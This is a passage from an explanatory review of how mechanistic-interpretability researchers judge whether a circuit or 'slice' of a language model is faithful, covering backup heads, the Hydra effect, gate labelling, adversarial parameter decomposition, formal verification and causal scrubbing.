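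The result also depends heavily on how thoroughly someone searches. A small gap on random subsets is weak evidence of completeness, since this slice passed that test, but a more thorough search then found a gap almost as large as the full effect.

### The Hydra effect

GPT-2 small was trained with dropout, so backups might have been limited to models trained that way. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found similar behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family, trained without dropout. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as which sport Honus Wagner played.

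Researchers measured each layer's importance in two ways. The direct effect is what a layer's output adds to the logit of the predicted token, with later layers held fixed. The total effect is how much that logit changes when they ablate the layer and let later layers respond. For most layers and prompts, the total effect was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because ablating a layer should also harm later layers that rely on it. Outside the late layers, the two measures were poorly correlated.

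To find out why, McGrath and colleagues recorded every layer's direct effect in an ordinary run, ablated one attention layer, and recorded the direct effects again. They ablated the layer by replacing its values with those from 15 other prompts and averaged the results. In one example, ablating the attention in layer 18 made the attention in layer 20 contribute more than before, while other attention layers hardly changed. They named this compensation the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

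Some late MLP layers also compensated. They normally lower the logit of the most likely token, which McGrath and colleagues call erasure, but they lowered it less when the attention layer that had raised it was ablated. At the middle layers, the extra contribution from attention and the weaker erasure together made up for about 70% of the lost logit contribution. Ablating a layer that directly adds 1 to the logit would then lower the logit by only about 0.3.

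Backups account for only part of the 70%. The compensation was most predictable at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance in how later layers changed, but almost all of it there came from weaker erasure. Nothing took over the missing layer's job; a mechanism that normally opposes that layer had less to oppose.

McGrath and colleagues illustrate the difference with a small formula, $y = x + f(x,u)$, in which $x$ normally equals the input $u$ and a researcher sets $x$ to 0. With self-repair, $f$ is normally 0 but becomes $u$ when the researcher sets $x$ to 0, so $y$ stays at $u$. With erasure, $f = -x$ always cancels $x$, so $y$ stays at 0. Removing $x$ leaves $y$ unchanged in both cases, but only the self-repair formula contains a backup.

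These results show that backups can form without dropout, but their actual cause remains unknown. McGrath and colleagues find the effect puzzling because models are never ablated in normal use, so parameters that help them survive ablation seem wasted. They conjecture that training sometimes breaks a component by accident, which would favor networks that can cope with the damage.

### Repair without a backup

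*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) describes two kinds of repair that follow the removal of a single attention head and need no backup component. In one of them, anti-erasure, neurons that would have lowered the right answer's logit lower it less. This resembles the behaviour of the late MLPs in Chinchilla.

The other comes from layer normalisation, the step between the residual stream and the logits that divides the stream by its overall size. Removing a head that wrote something large can shrink the stream, so the model divides by a smaller number and every other contribution grows. For example, suppose a head supplies 1 of a logit difference of 10, and removing it shrinks the stream by 5%. The remaining 9 becomes about 9.5, which recovers nearly half the loss.

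A defender of the second view therefore can't count every muted ablation as evidence of an omitted mechanism. In this example, no component outside the slice took over the ablated head's function, and adding more heads would not improve the explanation. A muted ablation does show that the head's total effect is smaller than its contribution in the ordinary run.

### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Most search methods remove parts one at a time, so they miss alternative mechanisms, as Heimersheim and Nanda's logic-gate argument explains. In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025) turn that argument into a procedure. They distinguish three kinds of gate among components that receive several edges. AND gates need all their inputs, OR gates need only one, and ADDER gates receive a share from each input and weaken as inputs disappear.

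Removing inputs one at a time finds the inputs to an AND gate but misses the inputs to an OR gate, and restoring them one at a time does the reverse. Both searches find the inputs to an ADDER gate, because each input adds its own share to the result.

Chen and colleagues compare the two searches to label each edge: AND if only the removal search finds it, OR if only the restoration search finds it, and ADDER if both do. The two searches must return about the same number of edges. Otherwise, ADDER edges found only by the search that returns more edges will be mislabeled.

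The methods from the first view miss parallel and backup mechanisms in different ways. ACDC deletes edges as it goes, so it keeps only one input of an OR gate, and which one it keeps depends on the order of testing. EAP scores all edges with the full model intact, so on this analysis it finds no OR edges.

#### The combined search

Chen and colleagues modify each method to use both directions. The new objective is to find a slice $C$ of limited size that minimises

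$$D\big(p_M(x)\,\|\,p_C(x,\tilde{x})\big) + D\big(p_M(\tilde{x})\,\|\,p_C(\tilde{x},x)\big)$$

where $x$ is the clean prompt, $\tilde{x}$ the corrupted one, $p_M$ the model's prediction and $D$ a distance between predictions. In the first term, the slice carries clean values and everything outside it carries corrupted ones. The term is small if the slice can reproduce the clean output by itself, as the first view requires. The second term swaps the two, so that only the slice is corrupted. It is small if damaging the slice does as much harm as corrupting the whole model, which means that no intact alternative remains outside.

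This second requirement is narrower than that of Wang and colleagues because it covers only one choice of $K$, the whole slice. Chen and colleagues prefer it because a poor sample of subsets gives unreliable results. They also prove that the smallest slice that meets it needs all the OR and ADDER edges but only one edge from each AND gate, since cutting one is enough to disable the gate. Such a slice could not run on its own. The smallest slice that reproduces the output needs all the AND and ADDER edges but only one edge from each OR gate, so neither requirement can replace the other.

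They tested the combined search on GPT-2 small with ACDC, EAP and Edge Pruning, which learns a mask over the edges. The tasks were identifying indirect objects, greater-than comparisons, and choosing between "themselves" and "herself" after sentences like "Many girls insulted". Slices ranged from 100 to 5,000 edges. Removing a slice found by the combined search damaged the model more than removing a slice with the same number of edges found by the usual search. The combined search improved EAP's results most, as the analysis predicts. When run on their own, the combined slices performed about as well as the usual ones, while slices found by restoration alone did worse.

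The combined search also gave more consistent results. Chen and colleagues ran each method 30 times and counted the edges on which pairs of runs disagreed. For indirect objects at 1,000 edges, the average disagreement fell by about 90 edges for Edge Pruning, 22 for ACDC and 5 for EAP. This fits the idea that the runs had been keeping different members of the same OR gates.

Some of the improvement is less impressive than it looks, because the second half of the objective is close to the completeness measure used to judge the result. Chen and colleagues' check on the gate labels is more independent. On the indirect object task, they took edges from gates of each type and removed either one or two that fed the same receiver. Removing one edge did about as much damage as removing two for AND gates, but little damage for OR gates. For ADDER gates, removing two did much more damage than removing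 one. OR gates almost always combined heads with the same function in the indirect object circuit, whereas AND gates tended to combine heads with different functions.

#### What the labels miss

The number of gates of each type depended partly on the search method, so the counts shouldn't be read as the proportions in the model. ACDC found roughly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, but the mask-based method found far more ADDER edges.

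The scheme also has no label for suppression. In the four-component model, only restoration detects A, B and C, and only removal detects D, so the two tests together find all four. But the rule would then label C an OR edge alongside A and B, although C delivers a wrong answer and can't substitute for either of them. It would label D an AND edge, although D suppresses C. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that other gates may exist, such as XOR (one input or the other, but not both), and argue that their three are enough to cover every edge the two searches find. However, a label can cover an edge without describing what the edge does.

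### Redundant features in newer models

The experiments above remove heads, layers or edges between them. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) suggests that the problem can be at least as severe for learned features. The study used Llama-3.2-1B and Gemma-2-2B, two small models released in 2024, with cross-layer transcoders. These are networks that imitate a model's MLP layers with learned features, each of which can write to several later layers.

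One of the methods Chen, He and Mesgarani compared replaced one feature at a time with its corrupted value, much as ACDC does with edges. On average, only about 185 features in Gemma and 255 in Llama had any effect, so the method had no basis for ranking the rest. They attribute the lack of effect to redundancy and compensation between features.

Most of those features might have been irrelevant, since a random selection of active features had to include about 4,000 to match the best 100 chosen by a gradient method. But some were evidently useful even though single ablations couldn't identify them. On the indirect object task in Llama, going from 50 to 200 features reduced the distance to the model's predictions from 1.33 to 0.85 when a gradient method chose them, but only from 1.26 to 1.22 when single ablations did.

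Testing features in pairs can reveal some of what single tests hide. Chen, He and Mesgarani define the synergy of two features as

$$\text{Syn}(f,g) = R(\{f,g\}) - R(\{f\}) - R(\{g\})$$

where $R$ is how far the features in brackets bring the output back from its baseline. Synergy is negative when the features duplicate each other, positive when they need each other, and zero when they simply add up. For A and B in the four-component model it is 4 − 4 − 4 = −4. In Llama, a feature that detects words starting with "J" had a synergy of −0.375 with one that detects "Jacob", and +0.156 with a detector of given names.

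However, some of the redundancy may come from the transcoder, which is a separate network from the language model. Chen, He and Mesgarani suggest that the "Jacob" feature could be a backup introduced by the transcoder's reconstruction of the model. A feature-level slice can therefore include an alternative mechanism that exists only in the transcoder.

*Causally Grounded Mechanistic Interpretability for LLMs with Faithful Natural-Language Explanations* (Mahale, 2026), a small study from a master's thesis, seems at first to provide a clear case of omitted backups. Mahale used activation patching to select six heads in GPT-2 small and tested them on 50 indirect object prompts. The heads scored 100% on sufficiency but only 22% on comprehensiveness, the share of the logit difference lost when Mahale ablated them, so the model kept 78% of its preference for the right name without them.

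This result agrees in direction with Wang and colleagues, since the six heads include all three name movers, but the numbers are weak evidence. Six random heads scored 28.8% on comprehensiveness, higher than the six selected heads did. "Sufficiency" here is the sum of the heads' separate contributions divided by the full logit difference. Mahale didn't run the six heads with everything else ablated, so the 100% isn't comparable to a faithfulness score. Comprehensiveness also varied greatly between prompts, with a standard deviation of 17 percentage points.

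### Contributing, redundant and dormant

People who call a mechanism an alternative or a backup may mean any of three things. It may have contributed to the output alongside another mechanism. It may have been active without making a difference, because the other mechanism was already enough to produce the output. Or it may have done nothing until someone damaged the model. The table compares these three cases for a component B that is an alternative or backup to A.

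| B's role | B in the ordinary run | Output if B alone is removed | Output if A is already gone and B is then removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributing | supplies part of the answer | falls by B's share | falls by B's share |
| Active but redundant | supplies an answer that A also supplies | unchanged | lost |
| Dormant | supplies nothing | unchanged | lost |

Removing components one at a time reveals the contributing kind, and leaving it out of a slice lowers the score, so there is a reason to include it even under the first view. The other two kinds are harder to tell apart because their last two columns are identical. In the four-component model, $\max(A,B)$ describes two components that are both active, while $A + B(1-A)$ describes a B that A suppresses. When A and B can only be on or off, the two expressions always have the same value, so no series of ablations that measures only the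 final output can separate them. A researcher has to look at what B wrote in the run without ablations.

Wang and colleagues and McGrath and colleagues both compared components' direct effects before and after removing other components. Several backup heads in GPT-2 small already supported the right name slightly, and supported it much more once the name movers were gone. Chinchilla's layer 20 was also already contributing, and its contribution grew. These components fall between parallel and backup mechanisms, so calling them dormant is a simplification.

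Evidence for the middle row is thinner. Mueller (2024) notes in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* that nobody had yet demonstrated, in a large language model, a group of components that are all active and have the same effect whether some or all of them are present. Contributions in a network usually add up, so removing any one of them changes the output at least slightly. The OR gates that Chen, Zhu and colleagues reported a year later may not be an example, because their test measured the output after removing one or two edges, and a dormant second input would produce the same pattern.

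### Does a dormant backup belong in the slice?

The main objection to the second view is that it includes components that did nothing on the prompt, as in the last row of the table. A slice is supposed to show how the model reached its output, and these components played no part in that. Including them describes a computation that would have happened in a damaged model.

Mueller examines cases of this kind using the philosophy of causation. Most interpretability research assumes the counterfactual theory, which David Lewis formalised in 1973. Under this theory, an event depends on a cause if the event would not have happened without the cause. Ablation applies this idea to a network. Philosophers have long known that the theory has trouble when an event has more than one sufficient cause.

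In one standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle. If both rocks hit it together, the breakage is overdetermined. It doesn't depend on either throw alone, because the other rock would still have broken the bottle. If Suzy's rock arrives first, her throw pre-empts Billy's. Her rock breaks the bottle, but Billy's would have broken it if she hadn't thrown. A backup head is like Billy's rock in this second case.

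The objection is right about the second version. Suzy broke the bottle and Billy didn't, so a record of causes should list only Suzy. But ablation can't show this. The bottle still breaks without Suzy's throw, so the test that rules out Billy also rules out Suzy. Mueller expects simple ablation to find the first cause and miss the backup, which is what happens when repair is partial, as in Chinchilla. If the backup were perfect, ablation would miss both. A researcher needs other evidence, such as direct effects in the ordinary run, to say that A produced the output and B didn't.

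Mueller's second problem is that dependence isn't always transitive. If a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives, the ducking depended on the boulder and the survival depended on the ducking. But the survival didn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would also have lived without it. In a model with a backup, component A may send a signal that keeps component B inactive. B's inactivity depends on A in the ordinary run, but the output would be the same if A sent no signal and B stayed inactive by itself. A search that keeps only what affects the output will delete the signal.

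Mueller thinks it is a mistake to delete every connection of this sort, because some of them are needed to explain how the model built its intermediate results. An earlier study of Pythia-70M, a very small model, had found a feature that continues numbered lists, but the slice showed nothing leading into it. Mueller searched for whatever affected that feature instead of the final output, and found a chain from detectors of single numbers to detectors of number sequences and then of increasing sequences. The search also returned features that respond to numbers inside citations, which may reflect the sample texts more than counting. Keeping every local connection would also soon make the slice unreadable.

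The objection is too narrow because it equates what the model computed with what the output depended on. On this prompt, the model computed the signal that suppressed B, and a full account of the run could include that signal. That doesn't make B a cause of the output. Mueller's analysis supports drawing B as suppressed by A, but not as a second source of the answer.

Researchers usually want more from a slice than the history of one run. Suzy broke the bottle, but stopping her would not have saved it, because Billy would have broken it instead. A developer who plans to disable a behaviour needs to know about such backup mechanisms. A slice meant to explain a task across many prompts should also include them, because a component that is dormant on one prompt may be active on another. Most of the backup heads in GPT-2 small are backups only for one task and do other work as well. When Wang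 and colleagues gave the model a repeated sequence of random tokens, most of these heads helped to predict the next token, as the ordinary name movers did.

Missing even a few of a network's many components may matter, Mueller argues, because some kinds of information may be stored redundantly more often than others, and a search would then miss those kinds systematically. Redundancy is also a problem when effects come in degrees, as they do in a network, and not only for the all-or-nothing causes in the puzzles. A redundant component's measured effect can still be close to zero, and researchers turn degrees back into all-or-nothing decisions when they set a threshold for what enters the slice.

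McGrath and colleagues leave open whether the component that acted or the one that would have compensated is responsible for the output. Niels and Iván regard including all backups as a design decision with arguments on both sides. The choice is easier once the purpose is fixed. An account of how the model produced a single output can leave out a dormant backup, just as a dynamic program slice leaves out the branch that didn't run. A subgraph used to support a claim about a capability, or about what will happen when somebody disables that capability, must include the backup and label it separately from the components that produced the output. Wang and colleagues' diagram, for example, shows backup heads as a separate class.

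## Third view: the slice holds under every combination of removals

In the completeness test, researchers remove only parts of the slice, which is why {A, B} passed without C and D. Under the third view, a slice is faithful only if the output stays the same whichever parts outside the slice researchers remove, alone or in any combination.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues, 2026) states this view as the condition that every set of components containing the slice must be sufficient for the output. The smallest such set is the slice itself, so the third view includes the first view's test. It adds the requirement that every larger set also be sufficient, which is trivially true of the whole model but not of the sets in between.

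The argument for this stricter rule is that anyone who presents a slice also claims that the rest of the model didn't matter for this output. If a part didn't matter, switching it off should make no difference, whatever else is on or off. The first view checks only the case where everything outside the slice is off, so it can miss parts that did matter.

Niels and Iván's two constant nodes, which output −1 and +1, are an example. Under the first view, the slice excludes them because removing both doesn't change the output. But removing only one would change the output, so each contributes to it. Bushnaq and colleagues count both parts of such a pair as important, and a slice that omits either one fails.

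An explanation without the pair is shorter and predicts the same output as long as nobody changes the model. But if a developer deletes one of the two for some other reason, the output will change, and they could not have predicted this from the shorter explanation.

### The four-component model again

The table applies the rule to $y = 4\cdot\max(A,B) - 3\cdot C\cdot(1-D)$, for which the full model outputs 4. The third column gives the lowest output possible from switching on any combination of the parts outside the slice.

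| Slice | Output on its own | Lowest output with other parts on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| {A} | 4 | 1 (C on, D off) | fails |
| {A, B} | 4 | 1 (C on, D off) | fails |
| {D} | 0 | 0 (everything else off) | fails |
| {A, D} | 4 | 4 | passes |
| {B, D} | 4 | 4 | passes |

{A, D} passes because C has no effect while D is on, and B can only supply an answer that A already supplies. So the test detects the suppressor D, which the first view missed, but still leaves out the redundant B. It also leaves out C, so {A, D} doesn't show what D suppresses.

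{A, B} fails this test and {A, D} passes it, the reverse of their results on the completeness test. Requiring both tests would cover both kinds of omission, but in this model only the full set of four components passes both.

Under the strict rule, but not the earlier tests, adding parts to a slice that passes can never make it fail, because every set that contains the larger slice also contains the smaller one.

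### Cutting up the weights

Bushnaq and colleagues divide the model's weights into parts, using a method called adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD). They don't use heads or neurons as the parts because a single head or neuron may do several unrelated jobs, and several heads may share one job.

1. **Split the weights.** The method writes each weight matrix $W$ as a sum of simple pieces, $W \approx \sum_c u_c v_c^{\top}$. Each piece is a rank-one matrix. It measures how far the incoming activations point in the direction $v_c$ and writes a proportional amount in the direction $u_c$. A matrix can have more pieces than it has rows or columns. Whatever the pieces fail to capture goes into a remainder, which should always be removable.
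2. **Estimate importance.** A second network reads the model's activations and gives each piece a causal importance $g$ between 0 and 1 at each position in the text. At 0, it should be possible to remove the piece, wholly or partly, without affecting the output. At 1, the piece has to stay.
3. **Set the masks.** Each piece is multiplied by a mask $m = g + (1-g)\,r$, where $r$ can be anything from 0 to 1. A piece with importance 1 always has a mask of 1. A piece with importance 0 can have any mask, and one with importance 0.4 can have any mask between 0.4 and 1.
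4. **Compare the predictions.** The model runs with the masked weights, and KL divergence measures how far its predictions move from the original ones. Ideally they would stay the same for every possible choice of $r$.

Training adjusts the pieces and the second network together to minimise

$$\mathcal{L} = \beta_1\mathcal{L}_{\text{adversarial}} + \beta_2\mathcal{L}_{\text{random}} + \beta_3\mathcal{L}_{\text{importance}} + \beta_4\mathcal{L}_{\text{frequency}} + \beta_5\mathcal{L}_{\text{remainder}}$$

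where the $\beta$s are fixed weights. The first two terms are the divergence under two ways of choosing $r$. The third penalises high importance values, so that each prediction needs few pieces. It pulls against the first two, because lowering a piece's importance allows its mask to do more damage. The fourth puts a slightly more than proportional penalty on pieces that are important for many tokens, which encourages training to split a piece that does two unrelated jobs. The last keeps the remainder small.

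The strict rule matters especially here because the method also determines the pieces. Without the rule, a useless decomposition could look perfect: for each prompt, one could invent a piece that gives the right output and mark it as the only important one. Each slice would reproduce the output by itself but reveal nothing about the model, since one could construct the pieces from the outputs alone. The strict rule excludes this because the pieces invented for other prompts must not disrupt the output when they are on. Bushnaq and colleagues hope that the same property will let them combine explanations of single prompts into more general ones.

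### Random and adversarial masks

There are too many choices of $r$ to test them all. In the model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, about 9,800 pieces are unimportant at a typical position, so there are about $2^{9{,}800}$ ways to switch them fully on or off, not counting partial removals. VPD therefore samples masks in two ways. Random masking draws each $r$ uniformly between 0 and 1. Adversarial ablation starts from some choice of $r$ and repeatedly shifts it in the direction that most increases the divergence.

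The slice {A} shows why random masks aren't enough. If B, C and D take random values between 0 and 1, the average output is 3.25, which looks close to 4. An adversary that starts with C and D at one half raises C and lowers D until the output reaches 1. In a large network, the damaging combinations can be so rare that random masks almost never include them. Bushnaq and colleagues found that when they trained without the adversarial term, an adversary could find masks that did more damage than random ones.

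They tested VPD on a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters that they had trained on part of The Pile, a large public collection of text. The method split the model's 24 weight matrices (not counting those for the embedding and output logits) into 38,912 pieces. About 10,000 of these remained in use, and an average of 205 were needed at each position in a text.

The second network is much larger than the model it analyses. The dimensions in the paper imply more than 500 million parameters. Even so, the pieces don't reproduce the model perfectly. The original model's average next-token loss is 2.71. Random masks raise it to 2.84, and keeping only the pieces with an importance above zero raises it to 2.94. These differences are larger than they look, because the original model had already reached 2.94 after about 12% of its training.

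### The princess's crown

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find a slice for this prediction, Bushnaq and colleagues froze the pieces and searched for new importance values, making them as low as possible while keeping "her" likely. They ran this search in two ways. In one, each mask equaled the importance value, so pieces outside the slice were all off at once, as in the first view's test. In the other, they used random and adversarial masks. The table gives the probability of "her" for each slice.

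| Masks used in the search | Pieces | Slice alone | Random masks | Adversarial masks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything else off | 6 | 0.895 | 0.969 | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial | 150 | 1.000 | 0.999 | 0.443 |

The six pieces form two routes. One uses the last layer's attention to carry the information that a princess is female to the position of "lost". Removing the final piece of this route from the full model changes its top prediction to "his". The other route runs through the third layer's MLP, responds to the verb "lost", and makes a pronoun more likely.

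On the first view, this is an excellent slice. It is tiny and readable, and it predicts "her" more confidently than the full model does. It also works on "The lady lost her crown", where the six pieces alone give "her" a probability of 0.895. But the adversary reduces the probability of "her" to almost zero while leaving all six pieces fully on. The model must therefore contain other pieces that can push strongly towards different words, and pieces that normally counteract them. The small slice leaves out both, just as {A} leaves out C and D.

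Searching with random masks produced a 14-piece slice, but the adversary again pushed "her" below 0.0005. The results for "The prince lost his crown" were similar to those for the princess. The model gives "his" a probability of 0.512. A six-piece slice wasn't robust at all, but a 160-piece slice kept "his" at 0.383 under adversarial masks.

The choice of masks may not explain the whole difference between 6 and 150 pieces, because the search for the small slice also used a much heavier penalty on size, with a coefficient of 1.0 against 0.09. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the larger slice's robustness with a four-step adversary like the one used to find it, and an adversary with more steps might do more damage.

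The larger slice also fails in the other direction, by giving "her" a higher probability than the model does. Bushnaq and colleagues' 150 pieces alone raise it from 0.586 to 1.000, a larger overshoot than the six-piece slice produces. They themselves treat it as a warning sign when a small slice does better at the task than the model. The overshoot occurs because the search objective rewards a high probability for "her" and doesn't require the slice to match the model's uncertainty. Bushnaq and colleagues describe an alternative objective that compares the whole prediction at that position, which would suit the strict rule better.

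### Closing a bracket

The second case study uses the prompt "< u , v >", where the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547 after "v". The search that kept everything outside the slice off produced a slice of 14 pieces, which predicts ">" on its own but fails completely under adversarial masks. The search with adversarial masks kept 158 pieces. The two searches' size penalties (0.1 and 0.05) were closer than in the first case study, so this case is better evidence that the masks account for the difference between the slices.

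The most convincing result comes from the attention in the second layer. Removing its output pieces at "v" from the full model cuts the probability of ">" from 0.547 to 0.015, so this attention matters. Removing the corresponding pieces from the 158-piece slice leaves the probability at about 1.000 when everything outside the slice is off. Under adversarial masks, the same removal cuts it to 0.021, close to the full model's 0.015. A researcher who tested the slice only with everything else off would wrongly conclude that the second layer's attention is irrelevant.

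The small slices roughly capture the main routes, though it would be a mistake to infer that the other pieces did nothing. Two MLP pieces have the largest direct influence on ">", and both slices contain them. Removing one or the other from the full model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.158 or 0.243, and removing both lowers it to 0.046. The model then shifts probability to other closing marks such as ")", so it still appears to have the information that something needs closing, but not which bracket to use. In the princess case, the six pieces correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main routes in the larger slice.

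The larger slices are also much harder to use. Bushnaq and colleagues don't try to explain all 150 pieces behind the single word "her", and some pieces would add little to an explanation. In the bracket slice, for example, removing one attention piece in the last layer destroys the prediction, probably because that piece helps set the usual size of the activations. The slice must include it under the strict rule, even though it seems to have little to do with brackets.

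### Do published slices have the same problem?

Bushnaq and colleagues believe that the problem affects any method that selects parts with masks but doesn't search for damaging combinations of removals, which would include much of the work on circuits. In *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, a forum post about the same research, they write more cautiously of "some doubt" about the faithfulness of other subnetworks.

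The cautious version fits the evidence better. They didn't apply adversarial ablation to the indirect object circuit or to other slices made of heads and edges. Each of their examples also covers only a single prompt, and a slice chosen for one prompt is more likely to succeed by accident than one that has to work across a whole task, as the best-known circuits do. But the usual search methods don't rule the problem out, because a slice can score well with everything else turned off and still have it.

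*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (2024) had already tested the published circuits for indirect objects, greater-than and Python documentation against a different kind of worst case. It searches for the prompts on which circuit and model disagree most, measured by KL divergence, when the parts of the model outside the circuit take values from other prompts. It argues that an average score can hide a fraction of inputs on which the circuit behaves quite differently from the model. A slice could pass that test and still fail the third view's, because the search varies the prompts and doesn't look for the most damaging combination of removals.

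### How hard should the adversary search?

VPD's own slices fail the strict rule if the adversary has enough time to search. Bushnaq and colleagues took the importance values for full predictions and measured the divergence as they lengthened the adversary's search.

| Steps in the search | 20 | 40 | 80 | 160 | 320 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the model | 0.83 | 1.35 | 3.84 | 25.3 | 40.2 |

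For comparison, a model that gave every token in the vocabulary the same probability would have a divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the adversary has made the model far worse than that, using only pieces that were supposed not to matter.

Bushnaq and colleagues want more robustness than this, but they don't think complete robustness is the right goal. A network can store more circuits than it has neurons, most of them unused on any given prompt. Each unused circuit adds a little noise, and the noise mostly cancels out. Suppose 10,000 unused circuits each shift an output by 0.01, up or down at random. Their total effect is typically around 1. An adversary can keep the 5,000 or so that push upwards and remove the others, for a total effect of about 50. The slice would fail even though it contained every circuit the model was using in any ordinary sense.

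To make this harder, they require the adversary to use the same masks for a whole batch of texts. Noise differs from one text to another, so masks that do damage across the batch are more likely to exploit a systematic flaw in the decomposition. This restriction can't apply to a slice of a single prompt, so there they let the adversary control only the pieces that were important for predicting the prompt as a whole, and give the others random masks. The adversary can still exploit accidents of that one prompt, so the figure of 0.0005 may make the six-piece slice look worse than it is. Ablating the full model gave nearly the same result for the second layer's attention, so that result doesn't depend on the adversary alone.

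Researchers have not settled how much robustness is enough. Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals people might actually want to make. For example, if a developer removes the pieces that are important only for biology, the model should behave as before on other subjects. A combination that damages the output only when someone tunes it to a particular text would rarely come up. They admit that the unused circuits in the noise example still affect the output slightly, so a description without them is only mostly faithful.

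This standard is reasonable for editing a model, but it gives up part of the third view's appeal, which was that the rule would identify the parts that mattered regardless of how anyone planned to use the answer. With a limited adversary, the same part can count as unimportant after 20 steps and important after 320. Reports of adversarial robustness therefore mean little unless they include the number of steps and the restrictions on the search.

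It is also unclear whether VPD works on larger models. Bushnaq and colleagues describe their 67-million-parameter model as small. *Weights Read and Write Features* (2026) claims that VPD's pieces are uninterpretable in larger models and work poorly for editing those models, but the paper proposes a competing method, so the claim needs an independent check.

### Proofs instead of searches

An adversary may miss a damaging combination that exists. In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) replace the search with a proof. They use a verifier, a program that can prove bounds on a network's output over a continuous range of inputs without testing each one.

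One of their guarantees concerns the values that researchers put in place of the parts outside the slice. For a slice $C$, a model $G$ and a given input $x$, it requires

$$\lVert f_C(x \mid \bar{C} = \alpha) - f_G(x)\rVert \le \delta \quad\text{for every } \alpha \in \mathcal{H}$$

Here $\bar{C}$ is everything outside the slice, $\alpha$ is a set of replacement values, and $\mathcal{H}$ contains all the values that the parts in $\bar{C}$ can take on any input in a chosen region. The output must never change by more than $\delta$. To prove this, Hadad and colleagues join the slice and the full model into one larger network and use the verifier to bound the difference between their outputs. A second guarantee fixes the replacement values and covers small changes to the input instead.

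Hadad and colleagues tested the approach on four image tasks, including handwritten digits and traffic signs. When they chose slices by replacing the other parts with zeros or averages, only 33% to 63% of the slices met the first guarantee. Slices chosen with sampled inputs met the second guarantee in 10% to 47% of cases. The proven slices always passed and were about the same size. For example, slices for one set of small photographs had about 66 filters when chosen with the proof and 65 when chosen with zeros. But each proof on that task took about an hour and a half, while the ordinary search took a fraction of a second. The researchers acknowledge that current verifiers can't handle state-of-the-art models, so nobody can yet check the slices of a large language model this way.

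Their theoretical results apply more widely. They call a test monotonic if adding parts to a faithful slice never makes it unfaithful. The third view's test is monotonic. With such a test, a simple search that deletes one part at a time always ends with a slice that would become unfaithful if any further part or group of parts were removed. In the four-component model, the search returns {A, D} or {B, D}, depending on the order of deletion.

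Another of their examples shows how much the strict rule can add to a slice. A small network combines six parts with XOR, which outputs 1 when an odd number of its inputs are 1. The first part equals the network's output. The second and third are identical and cancel each other, as do the fourth and fifth, and the sixth is always 0. If a slice only has to reproduce the output by itself, the first part is enough. Under the third view, the slice needs the first five parts, because removing any one of them from the full network changes some of its outputs.

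Hadad and colleagues also define blocking sets, which are groups of parts that no faithful slice can leave out entirely. When the test is monotonic, the smallest faithful slice is the smallest set that includes at least one part from every blocking set. In the four-component model, the minimal blocking sets under the third view's rule are {D} and {A, B}, so the model needs D, and it needs A or B but not both. A researcher who published these sets along with the slice {A, D} would also report the redundant B that the slice leaves out.

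## Fourth view: the slice carries out a stated algorithm

The tests so far determine which parts belong in a slice, but not what those parts compute. We can know that {A, D} survives every removal without knowing what A detects in the prompt or how D stops C. On the fourth view, a subgraph alone explains nothing, and it can be judged faithful or unfaithful only together with an interpretation, which states what each part computes and how the results combine.

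One reason to hold this view is that the same slice can support rival explanations. Two researchers could agree on all 26 heads of the indirect object circuit and still disagree about whether the S-inhibition heads pass on which name occurred twice or where it occurred. The faithfulness score can't settle this, because both researchers are scoring the same slice. But they would predict different results if someone replaced the heads' values with those from a prompt with the names in a different order.

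A list of heads also contains little that could be proved wrong. Barez and colleagues report recent calls for interpretability to produce falsifiable and reproducible claims, and a claim about what a head computes can turn out false in more ways than the claim that the head matters.

Wang and colleagues tested the roles of their heads, but mostly one class at a time. Two methods test a whole interpretation. Both replace internal values with values from other inputs and use the interpretation to predict the effect.

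### Causal scrubbing

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues, 2022) starts from the idea that if an interpretation is correct, many changes inside the model should be harmless. If a component only checks whether a number is greater than 3, its value on an input with a 5 should work just as well on an input with an 8. Causal scrubbing makes as many of these supposedly harmless changes as it can, all at once, and measures how well the model still performs.

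The post's example is a small network that receives three numbers. Components A, B and C read the numbers, and D reads their outputs.

1. **State the hypothesis.** The researcher draws a second, simpler graph and matches each of its nodes to a node of the model. Here A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, B checks the second number in the same way, and D checks whether either test succeeded. C and the third number don't matter.
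2. **Pick a reference input**, such as (5, 6, 7). Under the hypothesis, D is true.
3. **Swap D for an equivalent.** Choose at random another input on which D should also be true, such as (8, 0, 4).
4. **Do the same one level down.** On (8, 0, 4), A should be true and B false. So take A's value from a random input whose first number is greater than 3, such as (9, 1, 2), and B's value from one whose second number isn't, such as (7, 3, 8). C can have its value from any input at all.
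5. **Continue to the inputs.** A is supposed to read only the first number, so anything else that reaches A comes from yet another random input.
6. **Run the rest of the model** on this patchwork, record the loss, and average over many reference inputs.

No part of the patchwork has to come from (5, 6, 7), but the output should still be "true". If it often isn't, at least one swap was not harmless, so the hypothesis is wrong somewhere. When a component feeds several later ones, the procedure treats each route separately, so the component may have a different value on each.

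The result is a percentage, like the faithfulness score. The unmodified model's loss counts as 100%, and the loss with randomly shuffled labels as 0%.

### What survived in a parenthesis checker

Redwood Research applied the method to a small transformer that classifies sequences of parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. The hypothesis had three parts. The first was that three heads pass the important information directly to the output. Two check that the sequence has as many opening as closing parentheses and begins with an opening one, and the third checks that no parenthesis closes before one has opened. The second part described how the first two heads get their information, partly from an earlier head that computes the proportion of opening parentheses. The third part described how the remaining head computes the nesting depth at every position.

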